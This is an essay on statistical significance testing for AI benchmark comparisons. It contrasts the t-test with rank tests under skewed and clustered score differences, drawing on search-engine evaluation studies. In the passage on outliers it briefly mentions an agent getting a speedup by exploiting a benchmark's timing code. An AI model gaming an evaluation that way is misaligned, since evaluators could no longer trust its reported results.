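Skewed differences can make the t-test reject too often. Suppose A costs 1 cent less than B on 99% of tasks and 99 cents more on the other 1%. The average costs are equal, so the null hypothesis μ = 0 is true. A benchmark of 100 random tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of the tasks where A costs more. All 100 differences then favour A by about the same amount, so the estimated standard deviation is close to zero and the t-test almost always rejects the null hypothesis in favour of A being cheaper. The test's size is about 37% instead of 5%.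 With 1,000 tasks, it is still about 7%.

The danger is greatest when only one of the models has rare but severe failures, which makes their scores far from exchangeable. Switching to a rank test would not help in this example because A is cheaper on 99% of tasks, so the test would reject almost every time.

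## Do rank tests and t-tests ask the same question?

In the earlier cost example, model A is slightly cheaper than model B on 99% of tasks and much more expensive on the rest, so a rank test almost always finds A cheaper even though their average costs are equal. That result is correct for a customer who runs a single task, because A will probably be cheaper on it. For a customer who runs a million tasks, the result is a false positive, because the total cost will be about the same with either model.

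### What each test estimates

The t-test concerns the mean difference μ. The sign test concerns the chance that A beats B on an item where their scores differ. Its null hypothesis is that this chance is ½, which means the median difference is zero if exact ties are impossible.

The target of the signed-rank test is less obvious. Take two items with differences Dᵢ and Dⱼ. Their sum has the same sign as whichever difference is larger in absolute size. A positive difference with rank r therefore gives a positive sum with each of the r − 1 smaller differences, and also with itself. Adding up the ranks of the positive differences gives

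W⁺ = the number of pairs with Dᵢ + Dⱼ > 0

where each item also forms a pair with itself. In the earlier example with eight tasks there are 36 such pairs. Only the half-point loss paired with itself has a negative sum, so W⁺ is 35.

On a large benchmark, the signed-rank test checks whether the sum of two randomly chosen differences, D₁ + D₂, is positive half the time. *The robusTest package* (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022) gives the null hypothesis as a zero median for this sum. Half the sum is the average of the two differences, and the median of such averages is the pseudomedian. Of the 25 statistics textbooks that Urbano reviewed, 11 describe the signed-rank test as a test of the median, which is right only when the median and the pseudomedian are equal.

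The normal-scores test has its own target, which has no common name. This target is the amount that, subtracted from every difference, balances the positive and negative weights.

If the differences are symmetric about some value θ, then the median, the pseudomedian, the normal-scores centre and the mean (if it exists) all equal θ. Every test then has the same null hypothesis, θ = 0, and a rejection supports the same conclusion, so it makes sense to compare the tests by the number of items they need, as the Chernoff–Savage theorem does. Two unpaired samples don't need symmetry if their distributions differ only by a location shift. Emerson (2011), in *Some Observations on the Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test*, points out that such a shift moves the mean and every quantile by the same amount.

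If the distribution of the differences is not symmetric, the tests' targets can differ. For example, for an exponential distribution with mean 1, shifted down by 1, the mean is 0, the pseudomedian is −0.16 and the median is −0.31.

### Why a real gain is rarely a constant shift

Two models rarely differ by the same amount on every item. Extra training on chemistry mostly helps with chemistry questions, and there is no gap on items that both models answer perfectly or both fail completely.

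A ceiling on scores can also skew the differences. Suppose B's per-item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and A scores 0.2 higher wherever the scale allows it. Where B scores 0.95, A can gain only 0.05. The average gain is 0.18, and the differences have a tail on the low side.

Other fields have the same problem. *Another Argument in Favour of Wilcoxon's Signed Rank Test* grew out of a brain-imaging study in which the same location could be active in some people and inactive in others, partly because the scans never line up perfectly. The signed-rank test found activity at 11,817 of 27,401 locations and the t-test at 11,037. The paper adds that drugs also often help only some patients, even though researchers usually test for a shift.

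The tests can favour different models only if A scores higher than B on some items and lower on others. If A scores at least as well as B on every item and better on some, the mean difference is positive and A wins more items than it loses, even if its gains are uneven. *When is population mean rank a thing?* (2023) gives a similar condition for unpaired experiments, namely that a treatment which raises some values lowers none.

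### A benchmark on which the tests disagree

Suppose a benchmark has 400 items. A leads on 340 of them, by margins spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and trails by 10 points on the other 60. The average difference is (340 × 1 − 60 × 10)/400 = −0.65, with a standard deviation of 3.94, so

t = −0.65 / (3.94/√400) = −3.3

and the t-test rejects in favour of B, with a p-value of about 0.001.

In the Wilcoxon test, B's 60 wins take the top ranks, 341 to 400. A's 340 wins take ranks 1 to 340, which add up to 57,970. Under the null hypothesis, this sum has a mean of 40,100 and a standard deviation of about 2,314, so z = +7.7 and the test rejects in favour of A.

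| Test | Share of the total weight on B's 60 wins | Test statistic | Estimated centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | 64% | −3.3 | −0.65 (mean) |
| Normal scores | 35% | +4.8 | 0.85 |
| Wilcoxon | 28% | +7.7 | 0.89 (pseudomedian) |
| Sign test | 15% | +14.0 | 0.91 (median) |

The second column shows why the tests disagree. B wins on 15% of the items, but those items account for 600 of the 940 points of absolute difference between the models. A statistic favours B only if these items carry more than half of the total weight. The normal-scores test gives them more weight than the other rank tests do, but not enough to favour B.

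All the tests are working correctly. B has the higher average score, and A does better on most items. The tests have different null hypotheses, so there is no single difference between the models on which to compare their power. It is therefore meaningless to call the Wilcoxon test "more powerful" here because its statistic is further from zero, and the asymptotic relative efficiency is meaningless here too.

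### Equal averages with skewed differences

If B's 60 wins are each by 5.67 points instead of 10, the average difference becomes zero, but the ranks don't change, so the Wilcoxon statistic is still +7.7. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on the null hypothesis.

Emerson distinguishes two kinds for unpaired samples. The strong null hypothesis says that the two distributions are identical. The weak null hypothesis says only that some chosen summary, such as the mean, is the same for both. For paired benchmark scores, the counterparts are:

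- **Strong null:** the two models' scores on an item are exchangeable, so the labels A and B are arbitrary.
- **Weak null:** the models have equal mean scores, so μ = 0.

The strong null (exchangeability) implies the weak null (equal means) if the means exist, but the weak null does not imply the strong one. The signed-rank test needs differences that are distributed symmetrically about zero, which exchangeability guarantees and equal means do not. The test is therefore valid for the strong null but not, in general, for the weak one.

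The two hypotheses are the same when items are marked only right or wrong. Equal accuracy then means that A alone is right as often as B alone, so their scores are exchangeable. The choice between the hypotheses therefore matters only for measurements that can take more than two values, such as graded scores, costs and times.

A p-value can also have more than one meaning, because the same decision rule can be used under several sets of assumptions, each with its own interpretation (Fay and Proschan, 2010, *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*). A small signed-rank p-value is evidence against exchangeability. An analyst who also assumes a symmetric location shift can read it as evidence that one model has the higher mean. In the example with 400 items, that assumption is false, and an analyst who made it would reach a false conclusion about the means.

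#### Why more items make it worse

By the approximation in *Another Argument in Favour of Wilcoxon's Signed Rank Test*, the standardised Wilcoxon statistic for n items is centred near

√(3n) × (P(D₁ + D₂ > 0) − ½)

Suppose that in the whole population A leads by about 1 point on 85% of items and trails by 5.67 on the other 15%, so that the mean difference μ is 0. The sum of two differences is positive only if A leads on both items, which has probability 0.85² = 0.7225. The statistic is centred near 0.385√n. This centre reaches the critical value of 1.96 at about 26 items and doubles whenever the number of items quadruples.

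On a benchmark of 20 items from this population, the signed-rank test rejects 40% of the time at the nominal 5% level. It rejects 79% of the time on 50 items and 96% on 100 items, nearly always in favour of A. The t-test rejects between about 5% and 8% of the time at these sizes and approaches 5% as n grows, because its standard error comes from the spread of the differences and doesn't depend on symmetry. The normal-scores test's rejection rate also rises with n, but more slowly than the signed-rank test's.

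This example is extreme, but in Urbano's simulations with a smoother skewed distribution, the signed-rank test's false positive rate also rose, from 12% at 50 observations to 63% at 500.

The signed-rank test can't reliably detect asymmetry that leaves the pseudomedian at zero, so Urbano's conclusion that it in effect becomes a test of symmetry is not quite accurate. For instance, suppose A leads slightly on 70.7% of items and trails badly on the others. Then P(D₁ + D₂ > 0) = 0.707² = ½, and the rejection rate settles at about 8% as the number of items grows. The rate exceeds 5% because the usual variance formula also assumes symmetry. Ammous and colleagues correct this by estimating the variance from the data.

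*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, mentions checking for symmetry first but warns that failing to reject symmetry doesn't prove that the distribution is symmetric. Symmetry tests also have the least power on small benchmarks.

#### Unpaired scores with unequal spreads

Sometimes scores can't be paired, for example when two models answered different items. The unpaired Wilcoxon test, called the rank-sum test, checks whether a random score from model A is higher than a random score from model B half the time. It can go wrong in two ways when the two models' scores have different spreads.

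The rank-sum test can reject even when two distributions have the same mean. In a simulation in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, Fagerland (2012) drew 1,000 values from each of two skewed distributions with the same mean and median, but with standard deviations 10% apart. The rank-sum test rejected in 99% of runs with gamma distributions and 28% with lognormal ones. Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, rejected about 5% of the time in both cases. Fagerland doesn't treat the high rates as errors. In the gamma case, a random value from one distribution was smaller than a random value from the other 56% of the time, and the rank-sum test had high power to detect this. But it is the wrong test for someone who wants to compare means or medians.

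The rank-sum test can also use the wrong variance. Ammous and colleagues drew one sample from a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5, and a sample three times as large from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.04. Both distributions are symmetric about zero, so a value drawn from either one is equally likely to be the higher, and the probability that the rank-sum test targets is exactly ½. The test still rejected about 17% of the time at every sample size, while Welch's test rejected about 5% of the time in most settings.

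This happens because the rank-sum test calculates its variance as if the two distributions were identical. Here the statistic's true standard deviation is about 1.43 times the assumed one, and a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1.43 exceeds 1.96 in absolute value 17% of the time. If the larger sample had the wider spread instead, the same calculation would give a rejection rate of about 2%.

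Switching to normal scores isn't a general remedy. The blog discussion *Don't do the Wilcoxon* (2015) cites a 1964 paper by John Pratt on the lack of robustness of both tests. Pairing helps more. If two models' scores are jointly normal with equal means and unequal spreads, the signed-rank test is valid because the paired differences are symmetric about zero, even though the scores are not exchangeable.

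### The average or the typical item?

The mean is the right target when the total matters. A company that runs an agent on 10,000 tasks pays the sum of the costs, and the median cost is a poor guide to that sum. *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* (2013) gives the medical example of a treatment that raises the median cost per patient, because the treatment itself costs money, but lowers the mean cost by preventing expensive complications. The essay argues that if a treatment helps some people and harms others, its value must depend on how much it helps and harms them, as well as how many are in each group. It accepts rank tests for small experiments in which every effect should go in the same direction.

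The same argument applies in AI evaluation, where a model may occasionally give a disastrous answer. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) combined eight automatic measures of answer quality on 5,000 examples and ranked a set of models in several ways. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others, but close to last in every other ranking. A win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing answer was. Nitsure and colleagues prefer a criterion that compares the averages of the worst 1% of answers, the worst 2%, and so on up to all of them. The last of these is the ordinary mean, so a model that is ahead on every average can't have a lower mean than its rival.

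Ranking models by their means also always gives a consistent order, because each model has a single number, whereas comparing them by wins can produce a cycle. Suppose three models score as follows on three items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Model A beats B on two items out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, and all three have the same average score. The rank-sum test can also produce cycles like this. Ranking several models together doesn't solve this problem. *When is population mean rank a thing?* gives an example in which one group has a higher average rank than another when only those two are ranked, but a lower one after two more groups are added.

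The case for comparing models on the typical item is strongest when the scale is arbitrary. Suppose graders give marks from 1 to 5. Model A gets 4 on all eleven items, while model B gets 3 on six and 5 on five, so A has the higher average. If the graders had used 10 for the top mark instead of 5, B would have the higher average with the same judgements. The sign test gives the same result either way, but the signed-rank test doesn't, because the new label makes B's wins larger than A's.

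A few extreme scores may also be artefacts, such as a speedup an agent got by exploiting the timing code. Fagerland observes that a t-test is still a sound test of equal means when there are outliers, but that the mean may then describe the typical value poorly. One alternative is a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the example with 400 items, dropping the top and bottom 20% removes all of B's wins and gives A a lead of 0.91.

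In the experiments reported in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) found that average scores gave more reliable overall rankings but could underestimate strong models that made rare, significant errors. Pairwise comparisons were good at identifying such models but needed more data when ties were frequent.

Nitsure and colleagues would regard the same rare errors as a reason for caution. The disagreement depends largely on whether users will encounter the errors. A crash in the benchmark's own software is not evidence about the model, and the analyst should remove it or rerun the item whichever test they use. But if A really trails by 10 points on 15% of items, its users will see such a failure in about one of every seven tasks, and a test that limits the influence of those items understates their loss.

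## How often do these tests err on evaluation data?

To count false positives, researchers need pairs of models that are known to be equal. Real benchmark results don't provide any, because two models almost always differ at least slightly. Researchers therefore simulate scores, and most of their simulations imitate search engines.

Search researchers evaluate systems much as AI researchers evaluate models. At TREC, a long-running series of evaluations, every system answers the same search topics, usually 50, and gets a score on each. Each topic corresponds to a benchmark item. The most common score is average precision. To compute it, one goes down the list of results, notes the share of relevant documents so far at each relevant document, and averages these shares. A relevant document that the system missed counts as zero.

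### Comparing p-values on real results

The dispute over the Wilcoxon test in this field began with an analysis of real scores. Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, computed p-values for 18,820 pairs of TREC systems. In their example, system A averaged 0.258 and system B 0.206 over 50 topics.

| Test | Two-sided p-value |
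|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.011 |
| Permutation (random sign flips) | 0.014 |
| Paired t-test | 0.015 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.056 |
| Sign test (A won 29 of 50 topics) | 0.322 |

The bootstrap test repeatedly resamples the observed topics with replacement, computes the average difference each time, and shifts the results to centre on zero.

The same pattern held across the other pairs. Excluding pairs that were overwhelmingly different by every test, the p-values of the first three tests typically differed from one another by about 0.01, while the Wilcoxon p-values differed from them by about 0.15. Smucker and colleagues advised researchers to stop using the Wilcoxon and sign tests. They judged the other tests against the permutation test because it uses the difference in averages that researchers report.

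However, a test can disagree with the permutation test without being wrong. Urbano and colleagues point out that a test that always returned 1 minus the permutation p-value would constantly disagree with the permutation test but would have the same false positive rate. In *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2020), Parapar, Losada and colleagues add that the permutation test rejects about 5% of true null hypotheses. A test that correctly fails to reject in those cases would look wrong by Smucker's standard.

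### Two different systems with equal averages

In 2019, Urbano and colleagues built a simulation in which the null hypothesis was true by construction.

1. They picked two real TREC systems at random and fitted a distribution to each system's topic scores.
2. They fitted a copula, which describes how two scores vary together, separately from the distribution of each score. It captures, for example, a tendency to fail on the same topics.
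3. They replaced the second system's distribution with the first's and kept the copula. The two simulated systems then had exactly the same average.
4. They drew 25, 50 or 100 new topics from this model, ran five tests and counted the rejections.

They repeated this about 1.67 million times for each number of topics and each of five measures of search quality. Including the simulations of power, they computed over 500 million p-values.

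With 50 topics, the t-test and the permutation test rejected 5% of the time at the 5% level and 1% of the time at the 1% level. The bootstrap rejected 5.9% and 1.4% of the time, and got closer to the nominal levels with more topics. The Wilcoxon and sign tests rejected too often on average precision, and more topics made this worse. The Wilcoxon test did better on the share of relevant documents among the first ten results, where the differences were nearly symmetric, but it still rejected too often with 100 topics.

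A signed-rank test can fail even when both systems have the same distribution of scores, because equal distributions don't make the two scores on an item exchangeable. Suppose two models, A and B, each receive the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. Whenever B gets a mark from 1 to 4, A gets one mark more, and whenever B gets 5, A gets 1. A then leads by one mark on 80% of items and trails by four marks on the other 20%, so the average difference is zero but the differences are skewed. On 50 such items, the signed-rank test rejects about 44% of the time and the t-test about 6%.

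Urbano and colleagues measured power by raising the second system's true average by between 0.01 and 0.10. The sign test was the least powerful. The Wilcoxon test was slightly more powerful than the t-test when the measure was average precision, and slightly less powerful for some other measures. Its advantage is hard to interpret, because a test that rejects true null hypotheses too often usually rejects more false ones too. A fair comparison would first adjust the critical values so that both tests rejected true null hypotheses 5% of the time.

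The study also counted significant results that favoured the worse system. When the true gap in average precision was 0.01 and there were 50 topics, the t-test gave a significant result in 9.5% of simulations. In 0.7% of simulations the result was significant but favoured the worse system, so about 7% of the significant results were in the wrong direction. Results from underpowered benchmarks can therefore be misleading even when the test keeps its false positive rate at 5%.

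### One system run twice

Parapar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the Wilcoxon test. For each topic, they modelled the scores that a real TREC system gave to relevant and non-relevant documents. They then drew two lists of 1,000 documents from the same model and computed the average precision of each. Doing this for up to 50 topics produced paired differences between a system and itself, and they repeated the process 1,000 times per system.

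The Wilcoxon and permutation tests rejected the null hypothesis about 5% of the time. The t-test, the sign test and the bootstrap rejected it less often, especially with few topics. When Parapar and colleagues improved one of the models by raising the scores of its relevant documents, the Wilcoxon and sign tests detected the change most often. They recommended both over the t-test.

The Wilcoxon test was almost certain to pass this check. On every topic, both lists come from the same model, so swapping them doesn't change the distribution of their difference. The difference is therefore symmetric about zero, as the signed-rank test requires.

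The sign test's rate is probably also low because, with 50 topics, the test needs at least 33 wins for one side, which happens 3.3% of the time. The t-test probably rejects too rarely because average precision varies more on some topics than on others, and such a mixture has heavy tails. Heavy tails also give rank tests an advantage in power, as the earlier efficiency calculations showed.

*Testing the Tests* (Parapar, Losada and Barreiro, 2021) used a different model of the ranked lists and again found the Wilcoxon test the most reliable. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) extended the approach to experiments with 3, 5 or 10 systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level makes at least one false positive likely.

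One remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The analyst sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most 0.05 × j/k, and rejects the j hypotheses with the smallest p-values. This aims to keep the expected share of false positives among all rejections at or below 5%. With 45 comparisons, the threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.011, whereas the stricter Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.0011 for every p-value.

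When all the simulated systems were identical, the Wilcoxon test with this correction produced at least one false positive in almost exactly 5% of experiments with 50 topics. Corrected t-tests did so less often. When all the systems differed, the corrected Wilcoxon test was the most powerful of the corrected methods, and Otero and colleagues recommend it.

They also checked power on real data, using 35 systems and 687 topics. They treated two systems as truly different if their averages over all 687 topics differed by more than 0.05%, as 590 of the 595 pairs did. They then drew small samples of topics and counted how many of those differences each test detected. The Wilcoxon test again detected more than the t-test. But this check can't reveal false positives, because almost every pair counted as different and a test that always rejected would get a perfect score.

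### Skewed differences explain the conflict

In 2021, Parapar and colleagues suggested that the earlier simulations by Urbano's group favoured the t-test because they drew scores from standard families of distributions. In *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021) tested this explanation by reanalysing 125 million of the original p-values. The original study had also used smoothed versions of the observed scores, which required very few assumptions about their shape. The t-test performed about equally well with every kind of distribution, and the Wilcoxon test rejected too often on average precision with all of them.

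The copula mattered far more. Only one of the fitted families, the Tawn copula, could produce skewed differences between systems with the same score distribution. With that copula, the Wilcoxon test's false positive rate for average precision scores was about 15%. In the most skewed group of simulations, it reached roughly 25%, while the t-test's rate stayed between about 5% and 6%. The two tests were closer on the share of relevant documents in the first ten results, with rates of up to about 12% for Wilcoxon and 9% for the t-test.

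The original study chose the Tawn copula for only 22% of pairs. For the other pairs, the simulated differences were symmetric even if the real ones were skewed. Urbano and colleagues therefore conclude that their 2019 simulation favoured the Wilcoxon test. They concede that some of the skewness in real results may be an accident of which topics TREC used.

Urbano returned to that question in 2026 with 53,703 pairs of systems from more recent TREC evaluations. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution. Samples of 50 topics will show some skewness by chance, especially if the tails are heavy, but the observed values were well above what symmetric distributions with equally heavy tails would produce.

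How much skewness does it take to cause a problem? For differences that are close to normal, a standard correction to the normal approximation puts the centre of the Wilcoxon statistic, in standard errors from zero, at about

0.08 × |skewness| × √n

when the true average difference is zero. The table applies this formula to skewness values that Urbano took from the TREC data.

| Absolute skewness | Approximate share of TREC pairs below this value | Wilcoxon false positive rate, 50 items | Wilcoxon false positive rate, 500 items |
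|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 5% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 15% |
| 1 | 75% | 9% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 14% | 78% |

The rates are approximate, and least reliable in the bottom row, but Urbano's simulations support the growth with √n. From the 12% rate at 50 observations mentioned earlier, the √n rule predicts 66% at 500, and Urbano found 63%. The t-test, by contrast, improves with more data. Even at a skewness of 5, which only about one TREC pair in a thousand exceeds, its error rate was about 10% with 50 observations and close to 5% with 500.

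In the same simulations, heavy tails and coarse scores had little effect on either test's false positive rate once there were 50 observations. Urbano's case against the Wilcoxon test therefore depends on skewness. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes the original p-values are valid.

### Which simulation resembles a comparison of AI models?

Parapar's and Otero's simulations represent one system producing two sets of results on the same topics. Urbano's represent two different systems with the same average over all possible topics. Both groups measured false positives correctly, each for its own null hypothesis.

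A typical comparison of AI models is closer to Urbano's version. Models from different developers are already known to behave differently, so rejecting the hypothesis that they are the same model tells us little. Leaderboard readers want to know which model has the higher average on this kind of task, including on items that aren't in the benchmark. A simulation that addresses this question has to draw new items and allow the two models to have different strengths.

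The null hypothesis for real models is broader than the one Urbano and colleagues simulated, because models with equal averages can have different score distributions. Suppose A earns 0.6 on every item, while B earns 1 on 60% of items and 0 on the rest. Their averages are equal, but A − B is −0.4 on 60% of items and +0.6 on the others. On 50 items, the signed-rank test rejects about 44% of the time and the t-test about 4%. The skewness is only 0.4, so the formula above can badly understate the problem when scores take only a few values.

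Parapar's null hypothesis fits an experiment on a change that may have no effect. For example, a developer might reword a prompt slightly, or run the same model on different hardware, and test whether this affects the scores. If the change has no effect, the old and new scores are exchangeable and the signed-rank test is valid.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) is a less clear-cut case. It compares models trained on clean data with models trained on data that contain near-duplicates of benchmark problems. It uses the Wilcoxon test on the share of attempts that solve each problem, because the differences are "heavy-tailed and decidedly non-Gaussian". Neither property rules out a t-test, since the differences lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest evaluation has 125 problems. A better argument for the Wilcoxon test would be that the two sets of scores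 should be roughly exchangeable if contamination has no effect. A rejection would then be evidence of some effect, but the average effect would need a separate estimate.

For right-or-wrong items the two null hypotheses coincide, so the errors that remain come mostly from small numbers.

### Evidence from language models

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an average and relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew a model's true accuracy at random between 0 and 1, simulated right-or-wrong answers to 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and checked how often the interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, so a test based on such intervals would have an average false positive rate of 7.5% instead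 of 5%.

Part of the problem occurs when accuracy is very high or very low. If a model answers every question correctly, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models with correlated results on the same questions, and found that the usual paired intervals were too narrow on small benchmarks. They recommend Bayesian intervals instead. They did not test the signed-rank or normal-scores test.

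A paired t-test can reject too often when two models disagree on only a few questions. Suppose two equally accurate models disagree on four of 100 questions. All four disagreements favour the same model with probability 2/16, or 12.5%. When that happens, the t-test rejects at the 5% level (t = 2.03, p = 0.045), but the exact sign test doesn't (p = 0.125). Two strong models may have very few disagreements even on a fairly large benchmark.

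Arawjo provides the most direct evidence on rank tests for language-model scores. The study simulates right-or-wrong answers, scores between 0 and 1, and marks from 1 to 5, on evaluations of fewer than 100 items. For confidence intervals, it also samples from real benchmark results. For a single paired comparison with 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for scores between 0 and 1 and marks from 1 to 5, and the mid-p version of McNemar's test for right-or-wrong answers. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives p = 0.0625 in the example above, so it doesn't reject the null hypothesis either.

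Randomly swapping A's and B's scores on each item can create a true null hypothesis from real scores. This makes the differences symmetric about zero, however skewed they were before. A simulation built this way can check how the signed-rank test behaves when the models are exchangeable, but not when different models merely have equal averages.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares the permutation test with a paired Z-test, the large-sample version of the t-test, on differences simulated from a distribution symmetric about zero.

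The clearest evidence on skewed differences with equal averages comes from search engines and artificial distributions. Urbano's conclusion about the Wilcoxon test should also apply to language models wherever their paired differences are similarly skewed, since the mathematics is the same. The error rates may differ from those on TREC data, because many AI benchmarks have several hundred or several thousand items, far more than the 25 to 100 topics in the 2019 simulations, and a given amount of skewness causes more errors on a larger benchmark. A similar study for language models would need to fit the joint distribution of two models' scores, make their averages equal without making the differences symmetric, and then draw new items.

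Errors in the scores can matter more than the choice of test. Many evaluations use another language model as a judge. If the judge gives longer answers higher marks and model A writes longer ones, A may score higher even though human graders would rate the models equally. The t-test and the rank tests then detect a real difference in the judge's marks, and adding more items raises the chance of wrongly concluding that A is better.

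Tests on a judge's marks can give false positives even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations with marks from 1 to 5, the risk of false positives was highest at values of about 0.80 to 0.90 on several standard measures of agreement, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". Arawjo's remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the items, estimate the judge's bias from that sample and correct the test for it. Corrected versions of nine tests, including the t-test and the signed-rank test, kept their false positive rates near 5% across 2,046 simulated settings per test.

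## Where do independence and identical distribution fail in benchmarks?

A paired rank test is valid only if the items are independent, and the Chernoff–Savage theorem also assumes that all the paired differences come from one distribution. Real benchmarks often violate both assumptions. Dependence between items is more serious, because it can multiply the false positive rates of both the t-test and the rank tests. Differences between the items' distributions do much less harm, as long as one model's advantage is the same on every item.

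### Items that come in clusters

Benchmarks often contain several items from one source. According to Miller, the reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Programming benchmarks take many problems from the same code repository. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points to templates and families of paraphrases in safety tests. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) builds two sets of 180 prompts, each containing six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and counts the question rather than the paraphrase as the independent unit.

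Suppose each paired difference has variance σ², any two differences in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and different clusters are independent. The sum over a cluster of m items then contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The variance of the average difference is larger than the usual formula gives by the factor in brackets, called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where people from one neighbourhood tend to resemble each other. The paper defines ρ, the intraclass correlation, as the share of total variance that lies between clusters.

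If an analyst ignores the clusters, the standard error is too small by the square root of the design effect. With many clusters, a nominal 5% test then rejects a true null hypothesis with probability

2 × [1 − Φ(1.96 / √(design effect))]

| Items per cluster (m) | Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Independent items that 1,000 are worth | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 714 | 9.8% |
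| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 15.5% |
| 25 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 294 | 28.8% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 40.3% |
| 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 | 538 | 15.0% |

The last row shows that a tiny correlation in very large clusters raises the false positive rate as much as a moderate one in small clusters. Adding more clusters of the same size doesn't lower the rate, because it depends on m and ρ but not on the total number of items.

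### Ranking does not remove the correlation

Ranks limit the influence of extreme values, but the score differences on ten questions about one passage still tend to be positive together. In the normal-scores, Wilcoxon and sign tests, a higher difference never gets a lower signed weight, so if the differences in a cluster tend to be high together, their signed weights do too.

If the differences are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the correlation between their weights is ρ for the normal scores test, (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) for the Wilcoxon test and (2/π) arcsin(ρ) for the sign test. The table gives the false positive rates when ρ = 0.1.

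| Test | Correlation between weights | Clusters of 10 | Clusters of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test and normal scores | 0.100 | 15.5% | 28.8% |
| Wilcoxon | 0.096 | 15.1% | 28.0% |
| Sign test | 0.064 | 11.8% | 21.8% |

When items are clustered and score differences have heavy tails, rank tests can reject a true null hypothesis more often than the t-test. Suppose the items in a cluster share a small shift, perhaps because model A is slightly better at questions about one passage. A test that is good at detecting a small shift across the whole benchmark also picks up a small shift within one cluster. If the differences within a cluster have correlation ρ, and the test's asymptotic relative efficiency (ARE) compared with the t-test is q² for independent items, then the weights the test gives those items have correlation of about q²ρ. The Wilcoxon test has q² = 1.9 when the differences follow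 a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. With clusters of 50 and ρ = 0.02, the t-test would reject a true null hypothesis about 16% of the time and the Wilcoxon test about 25%.

Clustering also reduces the Wilcoxon test's advantage in power. If both tests use correct standard errors, the ARE becomes

q² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / [1 + (m − 1)q²ρ]

In this example the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.3, and it approaches 1 as the clusters grow. The precision of both tests then depends mainly on the number of clusters. For normal scores q² is at least 1, so the ratio is still at least 1 when the clusters differ only by small shifts. This bound is not guaranteed under other forms of dependence.

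### How strong is clustering in real evaluations?

Miller compared clustered standard errors with the usual ones, using scores from Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Design effect (ratio squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 3.5 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

These figures are for single models' average scores, not for paired differences. Pairing cancels much of the effect of a hard passage, so the differences on it remain correlated only if the passage suits one model better than the other. Miller gives a formula for the paired case:

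clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (sum of the deviations Dᵢ − D̄ in the cluster)² )

Adding the deviations within each cluster before squaring captures their correlation. Three deviations of +1 in one cluster contribute 3² = 9 to the total, while the formula for independent items would count 3. An alternative is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variance between clusters directly. Mandujano Reyes notes that the two methods can disagree when some clusters are more strongly correlated than others, so a disagreement can indicate that the correlation varies across clusters.

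*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark built from templates, tests advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions derived from each rule. For a model with 75% accuracy, correcting for clustering by rule widened the 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. In a paired comparison of the top two models, a t-test on individual questions gave a p-value about a third as large as the one from a t-test on the models' accuracy per rule.

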